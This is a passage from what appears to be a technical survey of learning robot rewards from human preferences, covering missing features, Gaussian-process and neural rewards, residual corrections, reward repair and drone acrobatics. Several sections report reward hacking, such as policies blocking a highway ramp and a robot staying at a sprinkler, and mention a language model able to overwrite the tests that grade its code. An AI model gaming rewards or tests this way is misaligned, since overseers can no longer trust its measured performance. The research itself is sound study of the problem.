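Sadigh and colleagues also asked real users to rate the resulting driving on a seven-point scale. After answering ten questions, each person rated trajectories based on their learned weights, a slightly altered version of those weights and a heavily altered version. Comparing the learned weights with the heavily altered ones tests whether they are better than something clearly different. The slightly altered version provides a harder test of whether the method has found at least a local optimum.

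People preferred the driving based on their learned weights, but most users ended up with very similar weights, so this doesn't show that the method adapts to individuals. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limitations of the features and the simulator. The procedure may also have contributed, because the estimate of each user's weights started from the same reference distribution instead of from complete ignorance, and ten answers may not have moved it far. If so, users may have been rating a generally sensible driving style more than their own.

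### When a feature is missing

All of this assumes the list of features is complete. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested what happens when it isn't. They simulated 500 users of a robot arm, each with random weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each user gave one demonstration, then compared ten pairs of trajectories.

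The established method in this test was DemPref, which roughly estimates the weights from a demonstration and then refines the estimate with preference questions. In the line of work behind DemPref, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that yes-or-no answers alone are a very inefficient way to learn a continuous function of many variables.

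Mehta and Losey's own method trains three small neural networks to score the robot's state directly, without a list of features. The networks learn to rate a demonstration above slightly distorted copies of it, and a preferred trajectory above the rejected one. The robot then computes the trajectory with the highest predicted reward.

Each method was scored by how far the true reward of the robot's final trajectory fell below that of the ideal one. With all three features, DemPref did better than the neural networks. When one feature was removed (results are averaged over the choice of feature), DemPref got worse as users answered more questions, and the neural networks were better by the end.

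Mehta and Losey explain that the robot interprets answers about the missing feature as answers about the two it knows. Bayes' rule can only redistribute a total probability of 1 among the given candidates, so even if every candidate is wrong, the one that fits the answers best gains whatever probability the others lose.

Suppose the user in the driving example cares only about smooth braking, which is not on the list. The program asks ten questions like the one above. The slow, wide trajectory happens to be smoother in eight of them, so the user picks it eight times. The program then assigns the cautious candidate a probability of 84%, which rises to 97% after 20 questions with the same proportion of answers. This belief also seems to fit the answers reasonably well, since a cautious user would pick the wide trajectory 88% of the time, close to the observed 80%. The car then maximises its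 clearance, perhaps by braking hard behind the other car, which this user dislikes.

Better question selection doesn't solve the problem, because the program compares pairs only by their listed features. It won't specifically search for two trajectories with equal clearance and different braking, the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

The same weakness appeared when simulated users corrected the arm's movements by pushing it. Mehta and Losey tested three tasks, in which the arm had to stay close to a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright. Coactive, a feature-based method whose only feature was the distance to the goal, treated every push as information about that distance. FERL, another feature-based method, first learned the missing feature from ten extra demonstrations. The neural networks outperformed both methods on the laptop and cup tasks, but their advantage over Coactive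 on the table task was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). When the list of features was complete, both feature-based methods did at least as well as the networks, and clearly better on the cup task.

A complete list therefore helps when feedback is scarce, though how much it helps depends on the feedback. In another test, each user gave six inputs, split equally between demonstrations, corrections and preferences, and the neural networks performed about as well as a Bayesian method with all the features (p = 0.548). The test had only 15 simulated users, so it is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

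All the evidence on missing features comes from simulated people. Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 volunteers, but it compared only methods that don't use features. The neural networks could replace the missing feature because the robot's state contained the information behind it. They couldn't do so for something the robot doesn't record, such as the contents of the opaque cup.

Sadigh's thesis also recognises that learning may never reach the true reward if a feature is missing, and proposes measuring the error. If the learned reward scores trajectory A 0.3 higher than trajectory B but the person prefers B, its errors on the two must differ by more than 0.3. In one example, an automated car used a learned reward to predict a human driver's actions. Sadigh used 100 comparisons to estimate the likely size of the error, chose a bound of 0.1, and searched for the most dangerous human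 behaviour within that bound. At an intersection, an error of 0.025 was enough to cause a collision. The car remained safe during a lane change, but the danger began at an error of 0.11, so a slightly larger bound would have reversed that result.

### Gaussian processes: the same features without the straight line

A complete list of features can still fail if the reward isn't a weighted sum of them. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing a kind of mini-golf, with eight targets that differ in value. Two features, the speed and angle of the shot, determine where the ball goes. But a reward that is linear in angle is always highest at one end of the range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. The designer would have to add features such as the distance to each target.

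Bıyık and colleagues instead model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The key ingredient is a measure of how similar two shots are:

$$k(\Psi_i, \Psi_j) = e^{-\theta\,\lVert \Psi_i - \Psi_j \rVert^2}$$

Here Ψ_i contains the features of shot i, and θ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If θ = 1, shots 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.78, and shots 2 apart have a similarity of 0.02. An answer about one shot therefore changes the estimated reward of close neighbours a lot but barely affects distant shots. The full formula subtracts a second term, which fixes the reward of one reference shot at zero and so sets the constant that preference labels can't determine.

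The program chooses questions by information gain, as in the linear case. Updating is harder, because the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process after a preference label. The program approximates that belief with a Gaussian process centred on the most probable reward function.

In simulations and a user study with the mini-golf robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that this method could learn rewards that a linear model can't express and used data more efficiently than the alternatives they tested. The method still needs a list of features, which must be short to keep the computation manageable. A list of only speed and angle, for instance, would describe where the ball goes but not whether the arm swings too close to a bystander.

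### Neural rewards with a manageable belief

A neural network needs no hand-written features, but keeping a belief over its weights takes a lot of memory. A network with two layers of 64 units and 17 input measurements has about 5,400 weights. Even a simple bell-shaped belief needs a table of about 29 million numbers to record how the uncertainty in each weight relates to that in every other.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reduces this to 40,000 numbers by allowing the network to vary in only 200 directions:

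$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

θ contains all the network's weights, and θ_* is a starting point learned from a small initial set of labels. The matrix A contains the 200 directions, which the program extracts from the path that the weights took during this initial training. The vector z contains the 200 numbers that remain uncertain. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the belief over z. It uses only the latest answer, so the program doesn't have to retrain on all the earlier ones. The program can then draw 100 different networks from the belief and use them to compute the information gain of each candidate question.

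Zhou and Bıyık tested the method on 12 sets of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, robot hands and mazes, with 60 questions for each. A synthetic teacher answered the questions, with errors following the Bradley-Terry model. On average, the method predicted unused labels at least as well as four alternatives. It was about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times faster than the slowest alternative. It still came first when every method used only five networks to choose questions, so drawing more samples doesn't fully explain its advantage.

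Of the three rules tested for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. The other two used disagreement between networks and the overall uncertainty of the answer. Overall uncertainty ignores how sure the user would be, so it has the same weakness as volume removal with the exact formula.

The method's predicted probabilities were also fairly reliable. On one walking task, it had the lowest calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies. It came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions. It is unclear whether 200 directions are enough for very large reward models. Images have to pass through a pretrained network first because the computation needed for each update grows too quickly with the size of the input.

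The better predictions did not lead to clearly better policies. When Zhou and Bıyık used the learned rewards to train policies on the recorded data, all the active methods had similar returns, level with or slightly below those of policies trained on the benchmark reward.

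## Correcting a rough reward with preferences

A list of features with unknown weights is one form of partial knowledge. Another is a complete reward function that is only roughly right. Engineers often have one because they need some reward to start training. They can then use preference labels to fix its errors instead of teaching the whole task.

### How a reasonable proxy goes wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied what happens when nobody fixes a reward's errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on them and scored the policies on the true reward. In one task, a program controls a few self-driving cars that join a highway from an on-ramp. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed.

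The two can favour different behaviour, although they seem nearly equivalent. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges, all 20 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 continue at 30, and the average across all 20 is 28.5. The proxy is therefore higher when the car blocks the ramp, even though its driver never arrives. In the experiment, small policy networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the cars on the ramp.

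With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. Four of these drops were sudden, so tests with a smaller network would have been little help in predicting them. More training and finer control of the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward in some tasks. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

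Omitting or replacing a quantity in the reward seems more dangerous than weighting it poorly, though nine cases are too few for a general rule. Only one of the four proxies that had the right quantities with the wrong weights caused a drop, compared with three of the four that measured a different quantity, such as speed instead of commute time. The ninth proxy measured speed only near the merge, and it also caused a drop.

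Capable policies don't always exploit a proxy. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points in the real game. But some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe.

The problem affects language models as well as simulated vehicles. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a programming task in which a language model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such models rarely fail completely and instead learn to look good under evaluation.

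### Reading a written reward as evidence

One response is to stop treating the written reward as a definition of the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that produces good behaviour there. In their model, a designer whose true weights are w* writes the proxy weights w̃ with probability

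$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, E[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

where φ(ξ) contains the features of a trajectory ξ, the average is over trajectories that the robot produces in the training environment when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the written weights into a belief about the true ones.

In their example, a robot crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thought of lava, and the training maps contain none. Any weight on lava would therefore have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about the true weight, even if the designer set it to zero.

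This uncertainty affects what the robot does only if the robot also plans cautiously. Suppose each square gives a reward of −1, and the robot can cross four squares of lava or take a detour over ten squares of dirt. It considers extra rewards of −10, 0 and +10 per lava square equally likely. The lava route then has a total reward of −4 on average and −44 in the worst case, while the detour always has −10. A robot that plans for the average therefore crosses the lava, and one that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

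In grid-world tests, this combination let the robot avoid lava that the proxy did not penalise. It also helped when two sensors had always agreed in training but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot avoided lava even when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. The results were much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

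A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using the robot's belief about the true reward well. They also required the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this condition and requires only that a program can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards.

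The assumption about the designer is harder to relax. It is reasonable if the designer watched the robot in training and was satisfied with the result. It fails for the highway proxy, which produces bad behaviour in the environment it was written for. The experiments also involved no human designers, so they don't test whether people's mistakes follow the formula.

### Adding a learned correction

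Preference labels can supply evidence that the written reward lacks. *Residual Reward Models* keeps the rough reward fixed and adds a neural network that learns a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here r⁰ is the rough reward, called the prior, and r′ is the correction. The network that computes r′ takes the robot's state, its action and the value of r⁰ as input. Training applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to r⁰ + r′. The correction lies between −1 and 1, so a prior with much larger values has to be scaled down first. Otherwise, the correction learned from the labels could never outweigh it.

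The prior came from three sources:

- **A hand-written rule.** For arm tasks, this was usually the negative distance from the hand to the object plus the negative distance from the object to its goal. For walking, it was a penalty for leaning over.
- **A language model.** GPT-5 received the task's source code without the benchmark reward and wrote five candidates. The experimenters kept the one that worked best and did not revise it during training.
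- **Demonstrations.** An imitation algorithm learned a reward from 50 recorded runs, or from 100 or 500 when the robot worked from images.

GPT-5's reward for the Walker shows how a sensible-looking prior can mislead. It gives up to 1 point for forward speed, 0.5 for an upright torso and 0.5 for height, so a robot that stands still earns half the maximum. The benchmark reward multiplies posture by a speed term, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's version also gives less reward for speeds above 1 metre per second. That is a mistake by the benchmark's standard, but it might have discouraged the running gait that Metcalf and colleagues got when they asked for a walk.

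The main experiments covered eight tasks with ten seeds each: four arm tasks, two walking tasks, and camera-image versions of two of the arm tasks. An oracle teacher gave between 500 and 10,000 labels per task. All three kinds of prior improved on PEBBLE, the underlying method. GPT-5's rewards were the best priors for the arm tasks but led to slower learning than the hand-written rule on the walking tasks. Demonstrations worked best on the tasks with images.

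Much of the robots' success depended on the corrections. On Button Press and Door Unlock, robots trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. With camera images, the hand-written and language-model priors alone led to almost no successes, because they couldn't use the object's current position, which the robot had to work out from the images.

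#### Correcting a reward instead of retraining it

On Button Press, keeping the demonstration-based reward fixed and learning a separate correction from preferences reached a success rate of 100%. A more obvious approach, which trains a reward network on demonstrations and then continues training the same network on preferences, stalled at 20%.

*Residual Reward Models* attributes the difference to the change of loss function. When training switched to preferences after 400,000 steps, the gradient, which determines how much the network changes, fell almost to zero, so the network stopped learning.

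This explanation may be too general, because another method makes a similar switch successfully. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) use much weaker prior knowledge, namely that some recorded behaviour is bad. They let a robot act at random for 50,000 steps, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward network to predict these labels. The robot then practises briefly with this data in its memory. This changes its behaviour, so the first questions put to the teacher don't cover the same bad behaviour again. After that, the same reward network learns from preferences in the usual way.

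Some of these labels are wrong, because a random action is occasionally good, but the errors are small as long as the behaviour is poor. Muslimani and Taylor added this step to four preference-based algorithms on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly reduced either. So changing the loss function doesn't always stop a network from learning. The result on Button Press comes from only one task and may depend on how the network was first trained.

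#### A prior with the wrong sign

In a harsher test, the experimenters multiplied the hand-written prior by −1, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. A robot trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the correction still reached a 100% success rate on Button Press.

A reversed prior can be corrected because it contains the same information as the original. Suppose the hand is 0.3 metres from the button. The original prior is −0.3 and the reversed one is +0.3, so a correction of −0.6 restores the original. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input and only has to learn to subtract twice that value. Within 50,000 training steps, the sum of the prior and the correction predicted nearly all the labels correctly.

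Recovery still takes time. On Door Unlock, the robot with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE did with no prior at all.

A good prior also makes wrong labels less harmful. On Button Press with 10% of the labels reversed, the method succeeded 16% of the time without a prior and 99% of the time with a hand-written one. With 15% reversed, the rates were 2% and 46%. Wrong labels can corrupt the correction but not the prior, so the robot always keeps some useful guidance.

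#### The Franka arm

The experimenters also trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a physical Franka Panda arm without further training. The arm had to reach a cube, push it to a goal, or pick it up and carry it there. The priors were very simple, such as the distance from the hand to the cube.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | Success with PEBBLE | Success with a prior and correction |
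|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33% | 45% |
| | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick and reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The advantage is decisive only on the hardest task, where PEBBLE never succeeded. On the other two, the prior mostly shortened training. Each rate is reportedly an average over five seeds with 20 trials each, but a few of the exact figures, such as 33.3%, can't come from 100 trials, so the number of trials may have varied. Only the finished policies were tested on the physical arm. All the preference labels came from the simulator's reward.

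### Repairing a reward that the robot exploits

The priors in these arm tasks are incomplete, but most at least draw the hand toward the object. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from proxies that lead to very bad behaviour. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also adds a learned correction g to the proxy. It differs in which runs the teacher compares and how the program fits the correction.

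The method needs a reference policy, which can be an older controller or a rough imitation of a few demonstrations. It doesn't have to be good. Each round has four steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. It records runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. The teacher compares every run of one with every run of the other.
4. The program fits a new correction to all the labels collected so far and adds it to the original proxy.

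If the robot is exploiting the proxy reward, the exploit appears in runs from the current policy, which can be compared with runs from the reference policy.

#### The three-term loss

A label that contradicts the proxy shows that the difference between two returns is wrong, but not which of the returns to change. The program could lower the reward of the rejected run or raise that of the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues resolve this with two extra terms:

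$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{proxy agrees}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{proxy disagrees}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual preference loss for the corrected reward. The second penalises any correction to either run in pairs that the original proxy already ranks as the teacher does. The third penalises corrections to only the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, so the rejected run's reward can be lowered without penalty.

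In run A of the highway task, the self-driving cars block the ramp, and the proxy return is 5. In run B, the reference policy merges clumsily, and the proxy return is 3. The teacher prefers B, but the proxy gives that answer a probability of only 0.12. Raising B's return by 4 points relative to A's increases the probability to 0.88, and there are many ways to do this. The table sets λ₂ to 1.

| Correction | Corrected return of A | Corrected return of B | Probability of preferring B | Penalty |
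|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Raise B by 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Lower A by 2 and raise B by 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 |

The ordinary preference loss is the same for all three corrections, but the choice between them affects how the reward ranks behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Suppose a smooth merge, run C, has a proxy return of 4 and is truly the best option. If the program lowers A, C has the highest return, and the next policy will try it. If the program instead raises B or splits the difference, B has the highest return, and the next policy will copy the clumsy reference.

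Lowering the bad option works especially well when the proxy's errors are all overestimates. But suppose the proxy gives the best option a return of only 2. After the first repair, the robot chooses C, and the teacher prefers C to B. The proxy already ranked that pair correctly, so the penalty discourages any further change, and the robot may never try the best option. To limit this problem, the program weakens both penalties as it collects more pairs that the proxy ranks correctly.

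### Four tasks with exploitable proxies

Three of the four test tasks come from Pan and colleagues. The fourth is a small grid world adapted from Leike and colleagues (2017).

| Task | Benchmark reward | Proxy reward | Result of training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Health, economic and political costs | Leaves out political costs | Strict lockdown even when infections are low |
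| Insulin dosing | The patient's health risk | Mainly the cost of treatment | Low costs but poor health |
| Highway traffic | Average commute time | Average speed | Self-driving cars block the ramp |
| Watering tomatoes | One reward for each tomato's first watering | Also gives reward at a sprinkler | The robot stays at the sprinkler |

For insulin dosing, the true reward and the proxy are swapped from the earlier study by Pan and colleagues, which used the health measure as the faulty proxy and included the cost of treatment in the true reward. Either set-up can test a learning method.

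Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with five others. The first learned a reward from scratch, much as Christiano and colleagues did, but added runs of the reference policy to the pool of possible questions. The second was the residual method. The third used no labels and trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, following *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025). The fourth and fifth combined this penalty with learning from scratch and with the residual method, respectively. The experimenters chose the penalty's settings using the benchmark reward, which gave the last three methods an advantage.

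The main results are averages over three seeds. After two rounds of labels, the repair method outperformed all five alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end it equalled or beat every alternative on every task, and its policies were always better than the reference policy. Learning from scratch was often unstable. In the tomato task, after about 1,800 labels, it produced a reward for standing on any tomato square, so the robot stayed on one tomato instead of watering them all.

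Three seeds are few for methods this variable, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran six more. Outside the traffic task, the repair method was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. This is a fairly weak test, because every extra round adds a chance of a significant difference. No alternative was significantly better than the repair method in any round after labelling began, which is more convincing.

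The method still needs a lot of feedback. Each round takes 361 labels in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Contractors working at the 2017 speed would need five to nine hours to label a single pandemic round, and these runs are much harder to judge than short clips of a walking robot. The labels also overlap heavily, since the 361 comparisons involve only 38 different runs.

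#### Removing and changing parts

Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary preference loss made the results worse and less stable on all four tasks. In the tomato task, the correction raised the reward for everything the reference policy did. The robot then visited the same three tomatoes as the reference policy and did not look for others.

Removing only one of the two penalties did less harm, reducing performance on the pandemic and insulin tasks but not on the other two. The three-term loss combined with the residual method's way of choosing questions matched the full method only on the traffic task, so both the loss and the comparison with a reference policy seem to matter.

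The reference policy's quality hardly mattered. An untrained, randomly initialised policy worked about as well, presumably because it still visited places that the proxy's policy avoided. The proxy's quality mattered more. When a random neural network replaced the proxy in the tomato task, the method did not get close to the best performance. Penalties that protect the original reward make little sense if that reward contains no information.

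The repaired rewards also worked for training new policies on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Training these policies for longer than during the repair did no harm on the traffic task and helped on the pandemic task, but performance on the insulin task eventually fell. Labels can only correct the exploits that appear in the recorded runs, and a policy trained for longer may well find others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is workable in a simulator, but the repaired reward still isn't safe to optimise without limit.

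### What the theory guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The teacher judges complete runs by regret and never errs, and the program fits the reward with the same regret model.
- The teacher compares every run that the current policy can produce with every run that the reference can produce.
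- The corrected reward agrees with all the labels, and each policy is the best possible one for its reward.
- The two penalties fade to zero over time, and the program doesn't add other policies to explore.

A policy that is optimal for the corrected reward has zero regret under that reward, so none of its runs has more regret than any run of the reference policy. If the policy didn't change in the last round, the teacher has already compared each of its runs with each reference run, and the corrected reward agrees with the teacher's answers. Therefore none of the policy's runs has more true regret than any reference run, so its average return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

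This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour but stops tracking it well once a policy optimises the proxy, and the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

However, the guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy. With a random reference, it ensures only that the robot will do no worse than random, although the robot did much better in the experiments. It also doesn't ensure that the policy will ever stop changing. And the experiments don't meet its main assumption, because their synthetic teacher compares summed rewards and makes Bradley-Terry errors. In the tomato task, slightly noisier labels did no harm, but performance fell when the noise doubled, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly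 only 75% of the time.

Another theorem bounds the total regret over many rounds for a version of the method that explores more deliberately. The theorem assumes that returns are linear in known features. The experiments on the four main tasks use the simpler version without this exploration.

### Why the residual method succeeds in one study and fails in the other

The residual method solved nearly every task in its own paper but did poorly in the tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The most important difference between the two sets of tests is what the robot does when it follows the uncorrected proxy. An arm that moves toward a button will sometimes press it. The teacher can then compare a press with a near miss, and the correction learns what the proxy was missing.

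The tomato proxy leads the robot to the sprinkler. The residual method compares runs of the current policy, and these runs include only the three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. The teacher prefers runs that water more of them, so the correction increases the reward for that part of the map. The next policy leads the robot there again, and its runs contain no evidence about the tomatoes elsewhere. More labels don't help if they keep coming from runs over the same few squares.

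In the repair method, the teacher sees behaviour that the reference policy produces outside this loop. The three-term loss then lowers the reward for the exploit without making the reward for the reference policy's behaviour too high, so the robot can still try other places.

The residual method recovered from the reversed prior on Button Press, even though that proxy was as misleading as possible. This result still seems compatible with this explanation, because the arm evidently moved in enough different ways for the teacher to compare, and one simple rule corrected the prior everywhere. A robot that never leaves one corner of a map cannot learn such a rule for the rest of the map.

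Other differences may also have contributed. *Residual Reward Models* used short clips, an oracle teacher and an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reimplemented the method with mostly complete runs, noisy labels and proximal policy optimisation. Their result is good evidence that the residual method can fail when the proxy guides exploration badly, but their experiment did not exactly repeat the original.

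### Who supplied the corrections

In both studies, nearly all the labels came from a benchmark reward that the experimenters knew in full, and only the learner had partial knowledge. The experimenters also prepared the methods using data from policies trained on the benchmark reward, which someone with only a rough reward would not have. These policies provided the demonstrations for the residual method and some of the runs used to choose the reward networks' settings for the repair method and its competitors.

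The exception is a small test in *Residual Reward Models*, in which five volunteers could see each clip's benchmark return. They gave 400 labels for a window-opening task. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often with the distance from hand to object as its prior than it did with PEBBLE.

Muslimani and Taylor tested their simpler form of prior knowledge with 16 people, most of whom had a background in AI. With 40 labels for one balancing task and 48 for another, it gave a significant advantage over PEBBLE in either final performance or speed of learning. They also surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with anyone other than the authors.

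Such a test would be especially demanding for reward repair. The insulin task divides each run into three clips, each covering nearly a week of glucose readings and doses. A doctor might judge one pair of clips quite well, but the first round alone requires 1,521 comparisons.

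## Drone acrobatics and exoskeleton walking: rewards nobody can write down

In a powerloop, a drone flies a full vertical circle and is upside down at the top. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small four-rotor drone to fly powerloops from 1,000 preference labels. The person who gave the human labels had earlier written a reward for the same manoeuvre by hand, yet often preferred the clip that this reward scored lower.

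### Why a formula falls short

For each step, the hand-written reward is

$$r = 0.5\,v - 3\,d - p$$

where v is the drone's speed along a target circle, up to a maximum, d is its distance from the plane of that circle, and p is a small penalty for abrupt thrust and rotation commands. A drone that moves along the circle at 4 metres per second but is 0.2 metres out of its plane earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, minus the penalty.

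A policy trained on this formula learns powerloops. But according to Merk and colleagues, people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and general impression, while the formula scores each step separately. Suppose one drone flies at a steady 4 metres per second and another spends half its time at 2 and half at 6. If 6 is below the maximum, both get the same total for speed, although the second loop may look rushed and uneven. A penalty for changing speed wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a loop that slows a little near the top may look better than one flown at constant speed. The designer would have to work out how much slowing looks good, then do the same for every other quality that viewers notice.

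### Rewards with a mean and a spread

Merk and colleagues created Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC) by adding three components to PrefPPO, *B-Pref*'s updated version of the 2017 method.

The first addition is a new preference formula. Five networks each predict a reward for every step of a clip, and the program calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the five predictions. For the whole clip, it adds up the means and combines the standard deviations:

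$$M = \sum_t m_t, \qquad S = \sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_A - M_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2 + S_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, predicted returns of 3 and 2 give a preference probability of 0.73, regardless of their spread. In this model, the probability is 0.92 if each return has a spread of 0.5, and 0.64 if each has a spread of 2. A label that contradicts the prediction therefore has less effect on the reward when the networks' predictions have a larger spread.

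If the networks agreed exactly, the spread would be zero and the formula would predict with certainty that the teacher prefers the clip with the higher return. This limit models a teacher who never errs, although Merk and colleagues describe it as the Bradley-Terry model. A single contrary label would then give an infinite loss. To prevent this, they add a penalty that keeps the average spread close to 0.05 per step.

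The formula also assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. A clip lasts 1.25 seconds, or about 62 steps at the real drone's rate of 50 commands per second, so a spread of 0.05 per step gives 0.39 for the whole clip. But a network that overrates one moment of a loop will probably overrate the next too. If the errors were the same at every step, the spread would be about 3.1, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty. It also measures only how much the networks disagree, and they may agree on a difference between two clips that a person can barely see.

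REC also gives the drone a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. At each step, the program takes the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, draws a random number from a bell curve centered on zero with that standard deviation, and adds the number's absolute value to the mean prediction. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation. A step with a mean prediction of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore earns about 0.6 on average during training, more than a step with a mean prediction of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

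Finally, before each round of reward training, the program tests every network on the newest labels and resets the worst one to random weights. This keeps the networks from becoming too similar and stops a bad one from distorting the mean and the spread.

### What the 88.4% measures

Merk and colleagues first tested REC with 1,000 labels from an oracle teacher. The teacher used the hand-written formula for the drone and the usual benchmark reward for the simulated Walker. The table gives the best average returns during training, with standard deviations over three seeds.

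| Training method | Powerloop | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| PrefPPO | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| PrefPPO with the new formula | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| The same with the disagreement bonus | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| The same with resetting (full REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the powerloop, REC reached 88.4% of the return of direct training, compared with 55.2% for PrefPPO. The gap in return, 143 points, is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so a few more runs could change it considerably. Direct training also varied a lot between seeds. Merk and colleagues report that drones often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip. Any such failures in direct training would lower the return used as the baseline for both percentages.

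Merk and colleagues write that the new formula and the disagreement bonus brought the largest gains on both tasks. Their results support this only for the Walker. On the powerloop, the bonus lowered the average from 281 to 154, and resetting then raised it to 382. Without resetting, a network that stays wrong may keep the disagreement high, so the drone keeps collecting a bonus for behaviour that can already be judged from the labels. With only three seeds, the drop may also be due to chance. On the Walker, full REC did slightly worse than the version without resetting, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

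These scores all measure how well REC recovers a reward that the experimenters already had, as in the 2017 experiments. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, once calls the hand-written formula the "ground-truth reward", but the human labels show why that name is misleading.

### Where the annotator and the formula disagree

One person then labelled clips for REC with the same settings. They saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them, leaving 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

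| | Annotator preferred clip A | Annotator preferred clip B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula preferred clip A | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula preferred clip B | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%). Random answers would have agreed about half the time. The agreement corrected for chance, calculated in the same way as for the Walker annotators, is about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

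Merk and colleagues blame the formula, because the annotator had designed it and knew exactly what the drone was supposed to do. That is probably much of the explanation, but the annotator may also have been inconsistent. Merk and colleagues don't report showing the same pair twice. If the annotator would have repeated an answer only 75% of the time, even a perfect formula would have matched just 85% of the labels. The program also favoured pairs on which the reward networks disagreed. These tend to be close calls, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs might be higher. The penalty for abrupt commands may also have lowered agreement, because a viewer can't see it directly. Christiano and colleagues removed torque penalties from their tasks for this reason.

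A policy could score near the maximum on this formula and still fly loops that the annotator dislikes. A low score wouldn't show that the annotator dislikes the loops either, as with OpenAI's backflip formula.

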